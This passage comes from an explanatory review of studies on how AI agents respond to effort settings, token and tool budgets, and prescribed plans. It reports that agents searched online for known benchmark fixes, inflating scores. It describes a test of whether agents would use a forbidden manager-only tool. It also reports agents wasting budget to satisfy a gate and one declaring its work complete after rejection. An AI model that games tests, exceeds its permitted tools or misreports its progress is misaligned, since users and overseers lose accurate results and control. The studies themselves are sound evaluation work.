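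The researchers then removed the history and blocked most network access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find the fix online on 9.1 percent of tasks at the low setting and 68.2 percent at xhigh, although none of these attempts could succeed. The xhigh setting contains no instruction to search. A user who picks it wants more careful work, which in an ordinary software job might sensibly include looking for an existing fix, but a new bug has no existing fix to find.

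This behaviour also made extra effort look more useful than it was. The table shows the percentage of the 44 tasks that each model solved at its lowest reasoning level and at the highest level tested, before and after the researchers blocked access to the answers.

| Model | Original, lowest | Original, highest | Corrected, lowest | Corrected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
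| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6 | 84.1 | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9 | 70.5 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Inkling | 18.2 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9 | 93.2 | 54.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1 | 84.1 | 54.5 | 72.7 |

In the original version, every model solved more tasks at its highest effort level. In the corrected version, the gain was smaller for all eight models. It disappeared for GPT-5.6-sol and became a loss for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, while Inkling still more than doubled its score. One task is worth 2.3 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The verification labels came from the corrected version, so they don't include agents checking their work against a fix they had copied from the history.

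### Turning reasoning off

The lowest setting on many scales is none, which turns reasoning off. This can raise the total cost, because an agent can replace reasoning with more actions. On a set of tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls at none and 5.4 at low, and the run at none cost 4.6 times as much. The model produced no reasoning tokens at none, but the charge for input rose from $0.0021 per task at low to $0.0258 at none, because each call processed the record again.

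In this case, the setting worked as named and the model stopped reasoning before it acted, but another kind of effort increased by more than reasoning fell. This made the run longer and more expensive.

On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3 percent of tasks with thinking turned off, the same as at xhigh and far more than the 57.3 percent it solved at low. This is probably because the "none" condition wasn't the lowest effort setting for this model. Sun and colleagues mention setting an effort level only for the other conditions. If they left it unset for "none", Anthropic's default for Claude Sonnet 5 applied, which is high. The "none" condition would then have differed from low in both effort level and whether thinking was on.

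Some newer models no longer allow reasoning to be turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests with effort set to none, and thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5.

### Effort and rule-following in office work

The tasks in these benchmarks are hard, but people also use agents for simple work. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol 14 office tasks, such as coding invoices, processing refunds and reviewing access rights. Each model did every task at low effort and at max, the highest setting OpenAI offers for GPT-5.6. All 840 runs took place in July 2026.

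The study also tested whether effort changed how well the agents followed rules. The agent had to bring a short queue of items to 100 percent completion, but the rules made one item impossible to complete. In the invoice task, for example, one invoice had no contract, so the agent had to suspend it. The agent also had a tool that would force the item through, but the prompt reserved it for a manager. In one version of each task, the agent saw a status message showing that using this tool would count towards completion. In another, the agent could learn this only by looking up how the office calculates completion. In a third, using the tool didn't count.

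The agents never used the forbidden tool at either effort level. With 95 percent confidence, the true rates of use at the two levels differ by at most 4.3 percentage points on Terra and 6.4 on Sol. Effort could still affect rule-following. The agents already followed this rule every time at low effort, so higher effort could not improve on that, and a rule they found harder to follow might have shown a difference.

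The temptation was also weaker than the design suggests, especially at low effort. Most agents had already set the blocked item aside when they learned that the forbidden tool would count. Agents learned this while the item was still open in only 30 runs, and 28 of those were at max effort, so only two runs provide evidence that a low-effort agent resists this temptation.

The extra effort went mostly into reasoning. The median number of reasoning tokens rose from 72 to 408 on Terra and from 103 to about 465 on Sol, while the median number of tool calls stayed at 16 on Terra and rose from 16 to 17 on Sol. Total output less than doubled, and runs took about 25 percent longer. Even at max, the models reasoned little about invoices compared with the software tasks, which supports OpenAI's claim that its models adapt to the difficulty of the work.

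The study's conclusion doesn't mention that agents were more likely at max effort than at low to consult information they didn't need for a correct result. In the version where the agent had to look up how completion worked, it found the rule about the forbidden tool in 40 of 84 runs at low and 61 of 84 at max on Terra. On Sol, it found the rule in 46 of 56 runs at low and all 56 at max. Xu and Wu are right that low effort was enough for these tasks, but if the optional document had contained an important exception, agents at low would have missed it more often.

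### Written instructions about the reasoning itself

Instead of choosing an effort level, a user can tell the model in words how to reason, for example to think in fewer than 80 words or to check its understanding first. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic advises developers to raise the effort level "rather than prompting around it" if the model reasons too shallowly on a complex problem. If effort has to stay low, Anthropic suggests adding a sentence that tells the model to think carefully.

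Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested how well models follow such instructions. They combined 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with six kinds of instruction about the form of the reasoning:

- reason only in a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end with a given disclaimer
- use the JSON data format
- write only in capital letters
- use no commas

A program checked whether the reasoning text followed the instruction, and the score was the share of answers whose reasoning did. For comparison, the researchers repeated the questions and instructions but asked the model to write its reasoning in the response and follow the instruction there.

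They tested six open models in October 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3 percent of the time in their responses and 15.6 percent of the time in their reasoning. Qwen3-235B did best on both, with 78.7 and 25.0 percent. No model reasoned in JSON or in capital letters when told to, although GPT-OSS-120B wrote 75 percent of its responses in JSON when asked.

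Even some of the successes may not be due to the instructions. Every model scored at least 27 percent on instructions to reason in a particular language, but 14 of those 52 instructions (27 percent) named English. A model that always reasoned in English would therefore score 27 percent without following the instructions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 100 percent, so it was clearly following them.

Of the six kinds, only the word limit is an effort instruction. The researchers set the limit at a length that 20 percent of a model's answers would meet without any instruction, so a score of about 20 percent means that the model ignored it. The finished benchmark took its limits from GPT-OSS-120B, which usually reasoned most briefly, so the limit is probably harder for the other models to meet, and they would probably score below 20 percent without the instruction.

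Telling a model that it had failed and letting it try again raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points, but every model stayed below 45 percent. The word limit showed the largest improvement, though Kwon and colleagues doubt that this was all obedience, because the model could see its earlier work on the second attempt and often needed less reasoning anyway. Compliance fell as the questions got harder. The correlation between accuracy and compliance across the five sources of questions averaged 0.78, and it stayed positive when the researchers controlled for reasoning length. If agents behave the same way, users will have the least control over reasoning on hard tasks, where they most want it.

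Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem by accident in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*. They had found that some reasoning habits, such as checking whether a method applies, were correlated with correct answers, and they wanted to know whether the habits caused the success. The obvious way to test this was to tell a model to use a habit more or less often, which is an instruction to redistribute effort. They first ran a simpler test on the 198 GPQA questions, telling open models to begin their reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model."

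Almost all the models failed. Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small put the sentence near the start of their reasoning more than half the time, and both did so only slightly more than half the time. Phi-4-reasoning-plus produced it in about 90 percent of cases, but mostly at the end of its reasoning. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the answer, after they had finished reasoning. The sentence has nothing to do with science questions, which might have made it easy to ignore, so the researchers also tried one in which the model promises to verify its understanding before it starts. The models failed in the same ways.

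The researchers then stopped relying on instructions and changed the reasoning directly. They had each model summarise its reasoning as a list of steps, add or remove steps, expand the list into a full text, and answer from that text. This raised the accuracy of three small Qwen3 models by 3.3 to 5.7 percent. How a model reasoned therefore affected its accuracy, at least for small models, but users couldn't control this through instructions.

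Longer reasoning may also make a model worse at following instructions about its answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems that each come with one to three requirements, such as a word limit, a language or a closing phrase. The requirements apply to the response, not the hidden reasoning. In May 2025, the best of 23 open models, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on 50.7 percent of problems.

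Fu and colleagues found that compliance fell as the reasoning got longer within each of three models they examined. Hard problems could explain this, because they both lengthen the reasoning and distract from the requirements. To test length directly, the researchers made a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer requirements it met. When they repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met all of them on 59.3 percent of problems, up from 43.8 percent, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. They suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer.

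Newer evidence doesn't suggest that this applies to current agents. If it did, raising the effort level would make them worse at following the rest of the prompt. Xu and Wu found no broken rules at low or max effort, and Anthropic recommends high effort on Haiku 5.5 for tasks that need strict instruction following. MathIF's direct test of length used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

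The gap between reasoning and answers lasted longer. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (February 2026) reports that models without special training still followed instructions considerably less well in their reasoning than in their final answers, both on MathIF and on a general test of instruction following. The paper attributes this to developers, who usually don't train models to follow instructions in their reasoning. Developers do train models to follow effort levels, even when the level is just a keyword in the prompt, as in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models.

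Outside researchers cannot run a test like ReasonIF on many of the strongest models. Kwon and colleagues left out Claude and OpenAI's proprietary models because their interfaces did not return the full reasoning. OpenAI still does not return the raw reasoning, though developers can request a summary. A summary may leave out checks that the user asked for, so it is weak evidence of whether the model followed an instruction about its reasoning.

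## Budgets stated in the prompt

A stated budget gives the agent a number, such as "at most 20 steps", instead of an effort level. To finish the task well within that budget, the agent has to track how many steps it has used, estimate how many the rest of the task will take, and decide how to divide the ones left. Suppose it has taken 12 steps and has just found the cause of a bug. If the fix and one test will take five more, it has three to spare, which it can use for a second test or leave unused. If it loses count, underestimates how many steps the fix will take, or uses the next six steps to read more files, it may reach step 20 with nothing finished.

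A count of the remaining budget is the easiest part to supply, because the harness can write it into the prompt. The countdown in Anthropic's task budgets covers thinking, tool calls, tool results and output, and is meant to help the model prioritize and finish gracefully. But a count isn't always enough. Lamb and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3.5 models often exceeded their budgets even though they were shown the total and remaining budget at every turn.

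### Estimating what remains

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can estimate how much more they will need. They let an agent work on a task with no budget and recorded the run. Then, for each turn, they showed the same model the record up to that point, including the amount spent so far, and asked how much more the task would take. The model had to give a range or declare that it could no longer finish within the limit. Because the questions came after the run, answering them didn't use the agent's tokens or change what it did.

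The researchers used four environments. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, had a limit of 2,500 tokens. Search-R1, which has questions that require several searches, had a limit of 3,500 tokens. SWE-bench, which supplied software bugs, had a limit of 160 turns, and a simulated warehouse had limits on money, time and storage space. For successful runs, the table shows how often the model's range contained the true remaining amount.

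| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Even the best hit rate is only about half, and the measure is lenient because a model could raise its rate by giving wider ranges. Models that were better at a task weren't always better at predicting how much effort it would take. Opus 4.7 fixed 71.9 percent of the SWE-bench bugs and GPT-5.2 Instant fixed 57.8 percent, but GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true amount more often.

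In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports the same bias in coding agents that predicted their token use before they started. Underestimating is worse than overestimating for an agent with a budget limit, because the agent will begin work that it can't finish within the limit.

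Models were also slow to recognise that a run would fail. In failed runs, they still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and this rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model called the task impossible would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule could save this much even though most of these warnings came late, because one early warning is enough to stop a run. It would have saved almost nothing on Search-R1, where runs were too short.

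Estimates didn't reliably improve as the run went on. Gemini 3.1 Pro became much better at predicting whether it would finish a Sokoban puzzle once it had seen some of its own progress, while Qwen3-235B became worse at predicting whether it would finish on SWE-bench. In the warehouse, the researchers compared the models' estimates with a simple calculation that multiplies the average spending per turn by the number of turns left. The models usually predicted storage use more accurately, but the calculation was often just as good for money. A harness could do this calculation itself whenever the number of remaining turns is available.

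Training helped models more with predicting whether they would finish a task than with estimating the amount. Fine-tuning on examples raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 25.5 to about 90 percent when predicting whether it would finish a Sokoban puzzle. After further reinforcement learning, the ranges it estimated contained the true amount 47 percent of the time, up from 10.5 percent. Small models trained on one environment and tested on another kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score.

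BAGEN measures forecasting, not compliance, because the recorded runs had no budget to follow. An agent could forecast perfectly and still ignore a budget, or forecast badly and stay within it by doing the essential work first and stopping when the budget runs out.

### Showing the agent what is left

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mostly tested agents that answered hard questions by searching the web. The agent had one tool for searching and another for opening pages, each with its own budget, and the harness ended the run when either budget ran out. Without any information about its remaining budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question with a budget of 30 per tool and 14.2 with a budget of 100. Its accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 such questions, rose from 10.5 percent with the smaller budget to 12.6 percent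 with the larger. The agent reached the limit of 30 on only 9 percent of the questions, so for most questions a higher limit couldn't have made a difference unless the agent knew about it.

The researchers then added what they call a Budget Tracker. After every tool result, it inserts a few lines into the prompt that give the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. At the start of the run, it also gives the agent a guideline for spending:

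- With at least 70 percent left, send three to five varied queries at once and open two or three pages.
- Between 30 and 70 percent, send two or three more precise queries and open one or two pages.
- Between 10 and 30 percent, send one narrow query and open at most one page.
- Below 10 percent, avoid the tool that has run low unless a call is essential.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8 percent of the questions correctly with the tracker and a budget of 10 per tool, about the same as with a budget of 100 and no tracker, but it made 40 percent fewer searches and cost 31 percent less. With the tracker and a budget of 100, its accuracy rose to 14.6 percent. That gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but accuracy rose on all three sets of questions for all three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. These models are now old.

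The tracker had its largest effect on coding, where the limit was tight. Gemini 3 Flash worked on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a limit on its total tool calls.

| Limit | Tracker | Bugs fixed | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 36.8% | 46.0 |
| 50 | Yes | 55.4% | 45.7 |
| 60 | No | 53.2% | 50.7 |
| 70 | No | 63.0% | 53.6 |
| 70 | Yes | 70.0% | 55.1 |

With a limit of 50 calls, the agent made almost the same number of calls with and without the tracker, but fixed 50% more bugs with it. The average of 46 calls suggests that many runs reached the limit. The most likely explanation is that the tracker let the agent see the limit coming and submit its patch before it was cut off mid-work.

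Because the tracker combines a count with a rule for using the budget, these results don't show the effect of the count alone. The rule probably mattered in the search experiments, since it specifies how many queries the agent should send at each stage. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that the agent opened more pages per search with the tracker, at 12.9 page views per 100 searches instead of 9.6. They interpret this as a shift from shallow searching to closer reading, but one run was limited to 10 calls and the other to 100, so the different budgets could have caused the change.

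### Changing the price of a tool call

When a budget is in money, the agent also has to work out how many calls it can afford. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models 500 requests to describe things that people had asked ChatGPT about, such as a product code. For each request, the model decided whether to search the web first. It had $10,000 for all 500 requests, and the experimenters varied the price of a search from $0 to $10,000. The model could afford to search every time at prices up to $20, but only once at $10,000.

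One version of the prompt stated how many more searches the model could afford. The other gave the price, the total budget and the number of searches made so far, and the model had to work out how many it had left. The results cover six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt stated the remaining number, most of them searched less as the price rose, but they regularly went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct often overspent even at prices above $50, where the budget covers fewer than 200 searches. The price had little effect on how much Llama 3.2 3B or Mistral Small 3.1 searched.

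When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none of them kept to the budget. The arithmetic is short, so the answer format may be part of the reason. In the published prompt, the model must state its decision before its reasoning, so a model without hidden reasoning can't calculate before it decides.

The better results may also be partly due to how often the models search by default. With no price in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B searched for only 30 percent of the requests, or about 150, so it could have kept to the budget at any price below about $66 without changing its behaviour. Gemma 3 searched for 92 percent, so it had to cut back at any price above about $22.

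A model with a limited number of searches should also save them for the requests where searching helps most. The researchers compared each model's choices with the best possible choices in hindsight. Agreement was weak, and it got worse as the budget grew. Some disagreement was unavoidable, since the models took the requests one at a time and couldn't know whether a later one would need a search more.

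The models' internal activations do seem to contain the information needed for better choices. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from these activations whether a model could answer well without searching. With searches limited to 40 percent of the requests, using the classifier to choose which requests got a search raised the average factuality score from 0.67 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 and from 0.74 to 0.78 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The comparison overstates how badly the models chose, because the classifier could rank all 500 requests before using any searches.

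### When the number is a minimum

A harness can enforce a ceiling by stopping the agent. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap for Anthropic's hosted agents that pauses the session at the limit and keeps the files and conversation, so the user can raise the cap and let the agent continue. A floor is harder to enforce. A harness can refuse to let the agent finish, but it can't ensure that the extra work is useful, because the agent can meet the floor by doing almost anything.

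Floors matter because agents often stop long before they have to. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that in AutoLab, a benchmark of long tasks, agents ended 65.6 percent of runs themselves, at a median of 32 percent of the budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped at 21 percent. In FrontierSWE, which allows 20 hours per task, 77.4 percent of runs ended early, at a median of 53 percent of the time. Agents that had recently improved their result were more likely to stop, so a lack of progress doesn't explain the early stops. The best predictor of a stop was having just submitted some work.

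These figures don't show disobedience, since a time limit isn't an order to use all the time. Stopping early is also sometimes right. *Termination Lag* (2026) studies the opposite mistake, where agents on coding tasks with a definite solution can keep working after their patch is already correct. Open-ended work has no such finishing point. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which an agent could check its remaining tokens, computing budget and time at any moment. Both projects ended with more than half of the budget for model calls unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The paper suggests that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about how long things take people.

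In June 2026, researchers tried several ways to make an agent use more of its budget and use it better. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would like. It could learn the judge's preferences only from the judge's scores on sample poems. Each score, or label, counted against a budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labels. With a larger budget, the agent used more labels but a smaller share of the budget.

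The experimenters first added general advice to the agent's instructions. It said that the judge's taste could be learned and that near-perfect scores were possible, and it recommended search methods such as trying very different hypotheses and running controlled comparisons. With a budget of 10,000 labels, agents that received this advice finished with better scores. They used slightly fewer labels and about 1.3 times as many tokens, putting the extra effort into thinking about the labels they had instead of requesting more.

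The part about learnability seems to have been especially important, although it contained no instruction about effort. When GPT-5.5 did the task with a budget of 1,000, adding only that part raised its final score from 0.133 to 0.412. A long passage telling the agent to really try did not improve results. An agent that has scored 4 out of 10 has a reason to continue if it learns that 9 is possible, but it learns nothing about the task from being told to try hard. Users often can't copy this method because they don't know in advance how good the result could be.

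The experimenters also changed the harness, in four ways:

- A submission gate saved each submission but told the agent that the final evaluation would open only after it had spent 95 percent of its labels.
- A "work harder" loop saved each submission and told the agent to keep improving it.
- A handoff replaced the agent with a new one whenever it submitted. The new agent received the saved prompt, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier results.
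- Compaction condensed the agent's record of the run every 40,000 tokens.

The gate came closest to an enforced minimum, and under it the agents used nearly all of their budget but got poor results. Late in the run, they scored large batches of poems from prompts they had already tested, only to use up the labels. Under the "work harder" loop, the agent said in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, and then stopped buying labels. On average, it still had more than half of its labels left.

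Handoff and compaction gave the best scores, and handoff combined with the advice roughly doubled the baseline score at every budget. Both methods shorten the text the agent has to read before deciding what to do next, rather than demanding more effort. They also helped with a budget of 1,000, where agents already used nearly all their labels. For that test, the experimenters gave each new agent only 200 labels and replaced it once it had used them. Agents in both conditions used roughly 2.4 times as many tokens for about the same number of labels. The results show clearly that the harness can change how much an agent does, but they come from one type of task with five judges, so they are weak evidence about which harness would suit other work.

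A harness can also use leftover budget for new attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a system called BATS that has the agent plan its search, check each answer against the question, and start again with whatever budget remains. With BATS and a budget of 100 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 87 searches per question and answered 24.6 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6 percent for the plain agent. The cost rose from about 10 cents to $1.10 per question. Accuracy fell to 18.7 percent when BATS stopped at the first answer that passed its own check.

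### Obeying the number and spending well

An agent can stay within its budget and still use more of it than the task needs. *ComputeWise* (2026) includes a task in which an agent plans an experiment with up to 49 training runs, though a reference schedule gets the answer after 24. The agent must schedule any interim checks of the results in advance, because the experiment can end early only at one of those checks or if the agent steps in. Of 48 plans by Claude models, 17 used all 49 runs. Those agents obeyed the limit but treated it as the amount to use. Nine of the 17 had planned a single analysis at the end. Opus included interim checks in 15 of its 16 plans, while Haiku included none.

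Using more model calls doesn't help much if the agent chooses its next steps poorly. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 1,200 model calls to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. The prompt always stated how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. One agent, called direct control, chose each action in a single step after reading the full history. With GPT-5.5, it used about 18 percent of the 1,200 calls and passed about 64 percent of the tests, the same as with a limit of 400. With Claude Opus 4.8, raising the limit from 400 to 1,200 increased its use from 376 calls to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3 percent.

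The researchers' other agent made each decision in four stages. It updated a short summary of what the run had established, listed possible next steps without being told the remaining budget, weighed those steps against the budget, and assigned the chosen work. This agent used 89 to 101 percent of its 1,200 calls, depending on the model. With GPT-5.5, its score rose from 64.1 percent at 400 calls to 71.5 percent at 1,200. The comparison can't separate the effect of the four stages from that of the short summary, which replaces the full history much as compaction does.

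The stages use up calls, and with a small budget this can lower the score more than the stages raise it. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the four-stage agent scored 56.6 percent, six points below direct control. With 1,200 calls, it scored two points above direct control.

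## Instructions to follow prescribed steps

To control which steps an agent takes, and not just how many, developers put a procedure in its initial prompt or in their project's context files. In experiments from 2026, agents followed a procedure best when it matched the way they already worked. Some instructions also had less effect as long runs went on, but researchers disagree about which ones and why.

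### Eight versions of one plan

The fullest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared SWE-agent's standard plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate) with seven alternatives:

- no plan at all
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with runs of the project's existing tests added at the start and end
- the plan with a summary of the changes added at the end
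- the plan with reproduction moved after the patch
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps

All four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) came out in 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how plans affect agents than of how well agents follow instructions in late 2026.

Without a plan, the agents had only a general instruction to resolve the issue. Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases in order, with other actions in between. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped the reproduction phase. The two DeepSeek models mostly read some code, patched it and stopped. All four models used the same harness, so these patterns probably come from training.

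The agents showed the same habits when they had the standard plan. Devstral-small consistently followed the plan's phases, while the other three tended to skip reproduction. When the DeepSeek models did reproduce a bug, they often did so before looking through the code.

Removing the plan lowered the success rate of every model. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose default behavior resembled the plan, and large for DeepSeek-R1, even though it had followed the plan least closely. Apparently, a plan can help an agent that doesn't carry out every step, perhaps by keeping the agent from submitting the first patch it produces.

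Models generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often than they did with no plan, so they seem to have treated the omission as a reason to skip that phase. This is good evidence that the plan influenced them. Neither model stopped reproducing bugs altogether, and both solved notably fewer tasks.

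GPT-5 mini performed much worse without the validation phase, since it normally used that phase to find and correct mistakes in its patch. Removing validation had little effect on DeepSeek-V3's performance, as the model tended to skip that phase anyway when it had no plan.

Adding phases to the plan, even sensible ones, could also lower success. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran the project's existing tests unprompted, and adding those runs to the plan made little difference to their results. DeepSeek-V3 did not usually run them unprompted, and under the longer plan it left out many phases and solved fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that the long test output led it to focus on problems with the test environment instead of the bug. The summary phase barely affected these three models, probably because it came after the real work. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse with the summary phase,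 but 413 of its runs contained the malformed tool calls that had also spoiled its results when the plan left out the reproduction phase.

When the researchers changed the plan to put bug reproduction after patching, Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading to patching, as the new order allowed, and solved 196 tasks, compared with 191 under the standard order. The gain was probably due to chance, since on tasks where its results under the standard plan were stable, its success rate was 38.3 percent with the standard order and 38 percent with the new one.

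The table shows average plan compliance scores (1 is full compliance), first for solved tasks and then for unsolved tasks.

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Without validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
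| Summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Reproduction after patch | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Repeated every five steps | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

For three of the four models, compliance never differs by more than 0.05 between solved and unsolved tasks. Only DeepSeek-R1 shows a large gap, and its broken tool calls could explain much of it, because a run that fails early neither completes the plan nor fixes the bug. Under the standard plan, compliance was significantly higher on solved tasks for DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, but not for the other two models.

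The score is a poor measure of how well agents followed the reordered plan. If the researchers kept their rule that only a test before the patch counts as reproduction, an agent that followed the new order perfectly would appear to have skipped reproduction.

The models might also have learned the standard workflow, or even the fixes, from public solutions to the SWE-bench Verified bugs. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs are harder and less likely to be in the training data. Compliance fell by 13 percent on average. The DeepSeek models often kept reading and patching without reaching validation. More generally, agents gave up early on writing tests to reproduce the bug and checked their patches with the project's existing tests instead. This comparison uses only 31 tasks because the models could solve so few of the others.

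### When leaving the plan is good judgement

GPT-5 mini skipped reproduction mostly on easy bugs, which may have been reasonable because reports of these bugs often include the fault's location. It followed the plan more closely on harder bugs, so its compliance was slightly higher on the tasks it failed than on those it solved, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.285).

Skipping reproduction sometimes seems to have been the better choice. Liu and colleagues found a common pattern in the 31 cases where an agent solved a task without the plan but consistently failed it with the plan. Under the plan, the agent wrote a faulty reproduction test, then repeatedly revised its patch without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and patched the bug correctly. The researchers warn that the model may have remembered the fix from its training data. If so, skipping the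 test worked only because the agent already knew the answer, and would be a bad policy for a new bug.

GPT-5 mini also often skipped reproduction when it had no plan, so it may have acted out of habit. That habit could still be sensible if the agent skips the step where doing so does no harm. To test this, a researcher could run the same easy bugs with a harness that rejects patches until the agent has reproduced the bug. If the success rate stayed the same and the cost rose, the agent was right to skip the step. The researcher could also tell the agent to reproduce every bug, even an obvious one. An agent that had used its judgement about a general plan should follow this more explicit instruction, while one that had acted out of habit might not.

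Users sometimes need the prescribed steps carried out as well as a correct result. An auditor who asks an assistant to open every file individually may need the inspection itself, and a developer may want to keep a reproduction test to catch the bug if it returns. An agent that skips such a step has disobeyed even if its answer is right. If it reports the omission and explains why, the user can at least object.

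Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor plan compliance but shouldn't train agents to maximise it. Their results support this for bug fixing, where an independent test can show whether the patch works.

### Instructions in context files

The plan study used one procedure that its researchers controlled. In real projects, developers write many kinds of instructions into context files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) matched 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had made in 268 public repositories. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a small program to check each one against the changed files. The researchers could test 2,053 instructions on at least one commit each.

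Compliance averaged 59.8 percent across instructions, but agents followed 54.4 percent of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3 percent in none. This split could partly reflect small samples, since the median instruction had only three relevant commits. However, among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2 percent were still followed either always or never.

Faulty checking programs are a more serious problem. The researchers inspected 94 of them by hand and judged that 27 didn't test the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. Such a program could fail every commit, so agents may have followed some instructions they appear never to have followed. Many other programs reported compliance whenever they found no violation, which could place an instruction in the "always" group without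 real evidence. The study also lacks a comparison with the same projects without the instructions, and an agent might use a naming convention because the surrounding code does rather than because it was told to.

For effort instructions, the most important result is that Voria and colleagues had to leave out instructions that they couldn't check from the changed files. For example, "Run the linter" is a clear instruction to run a program that checks code style, but the files don't show whether the agent ran it. Instructions about building and running software made up 8.8 percent of the clear, actionable instructions, but only 2.9 percent of those that also seemed checkable from the files. Among the instructions that the researchers could test, those about testing had an average compliance rate of 49.2 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for those about implementation. This difference held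 when the researchers required more commits per instruction. A study of effort would need the agents' traces, which public repositories seldom contain.

Instructions may also work better when they specify something countable. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined two versions of a chat agent that guided people through reflection in a randomized trial. In one version, 72 percent of replies kept to a two-sentence limit, and 98 percent of sessions had the scripted ending. The agent was worse at following instructions about its manner. When mildly cautioned against validating what people told it, it still did so in 84 percent of its turns. The other version used stronger wording, and the figure was 52 percent. The participants also differed between the versions, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Countable instructions could fail too, as when one version required at least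 15 participant responses per session and only 7 percent of sessions reached that number, though this depended on the participants as well as the agent.

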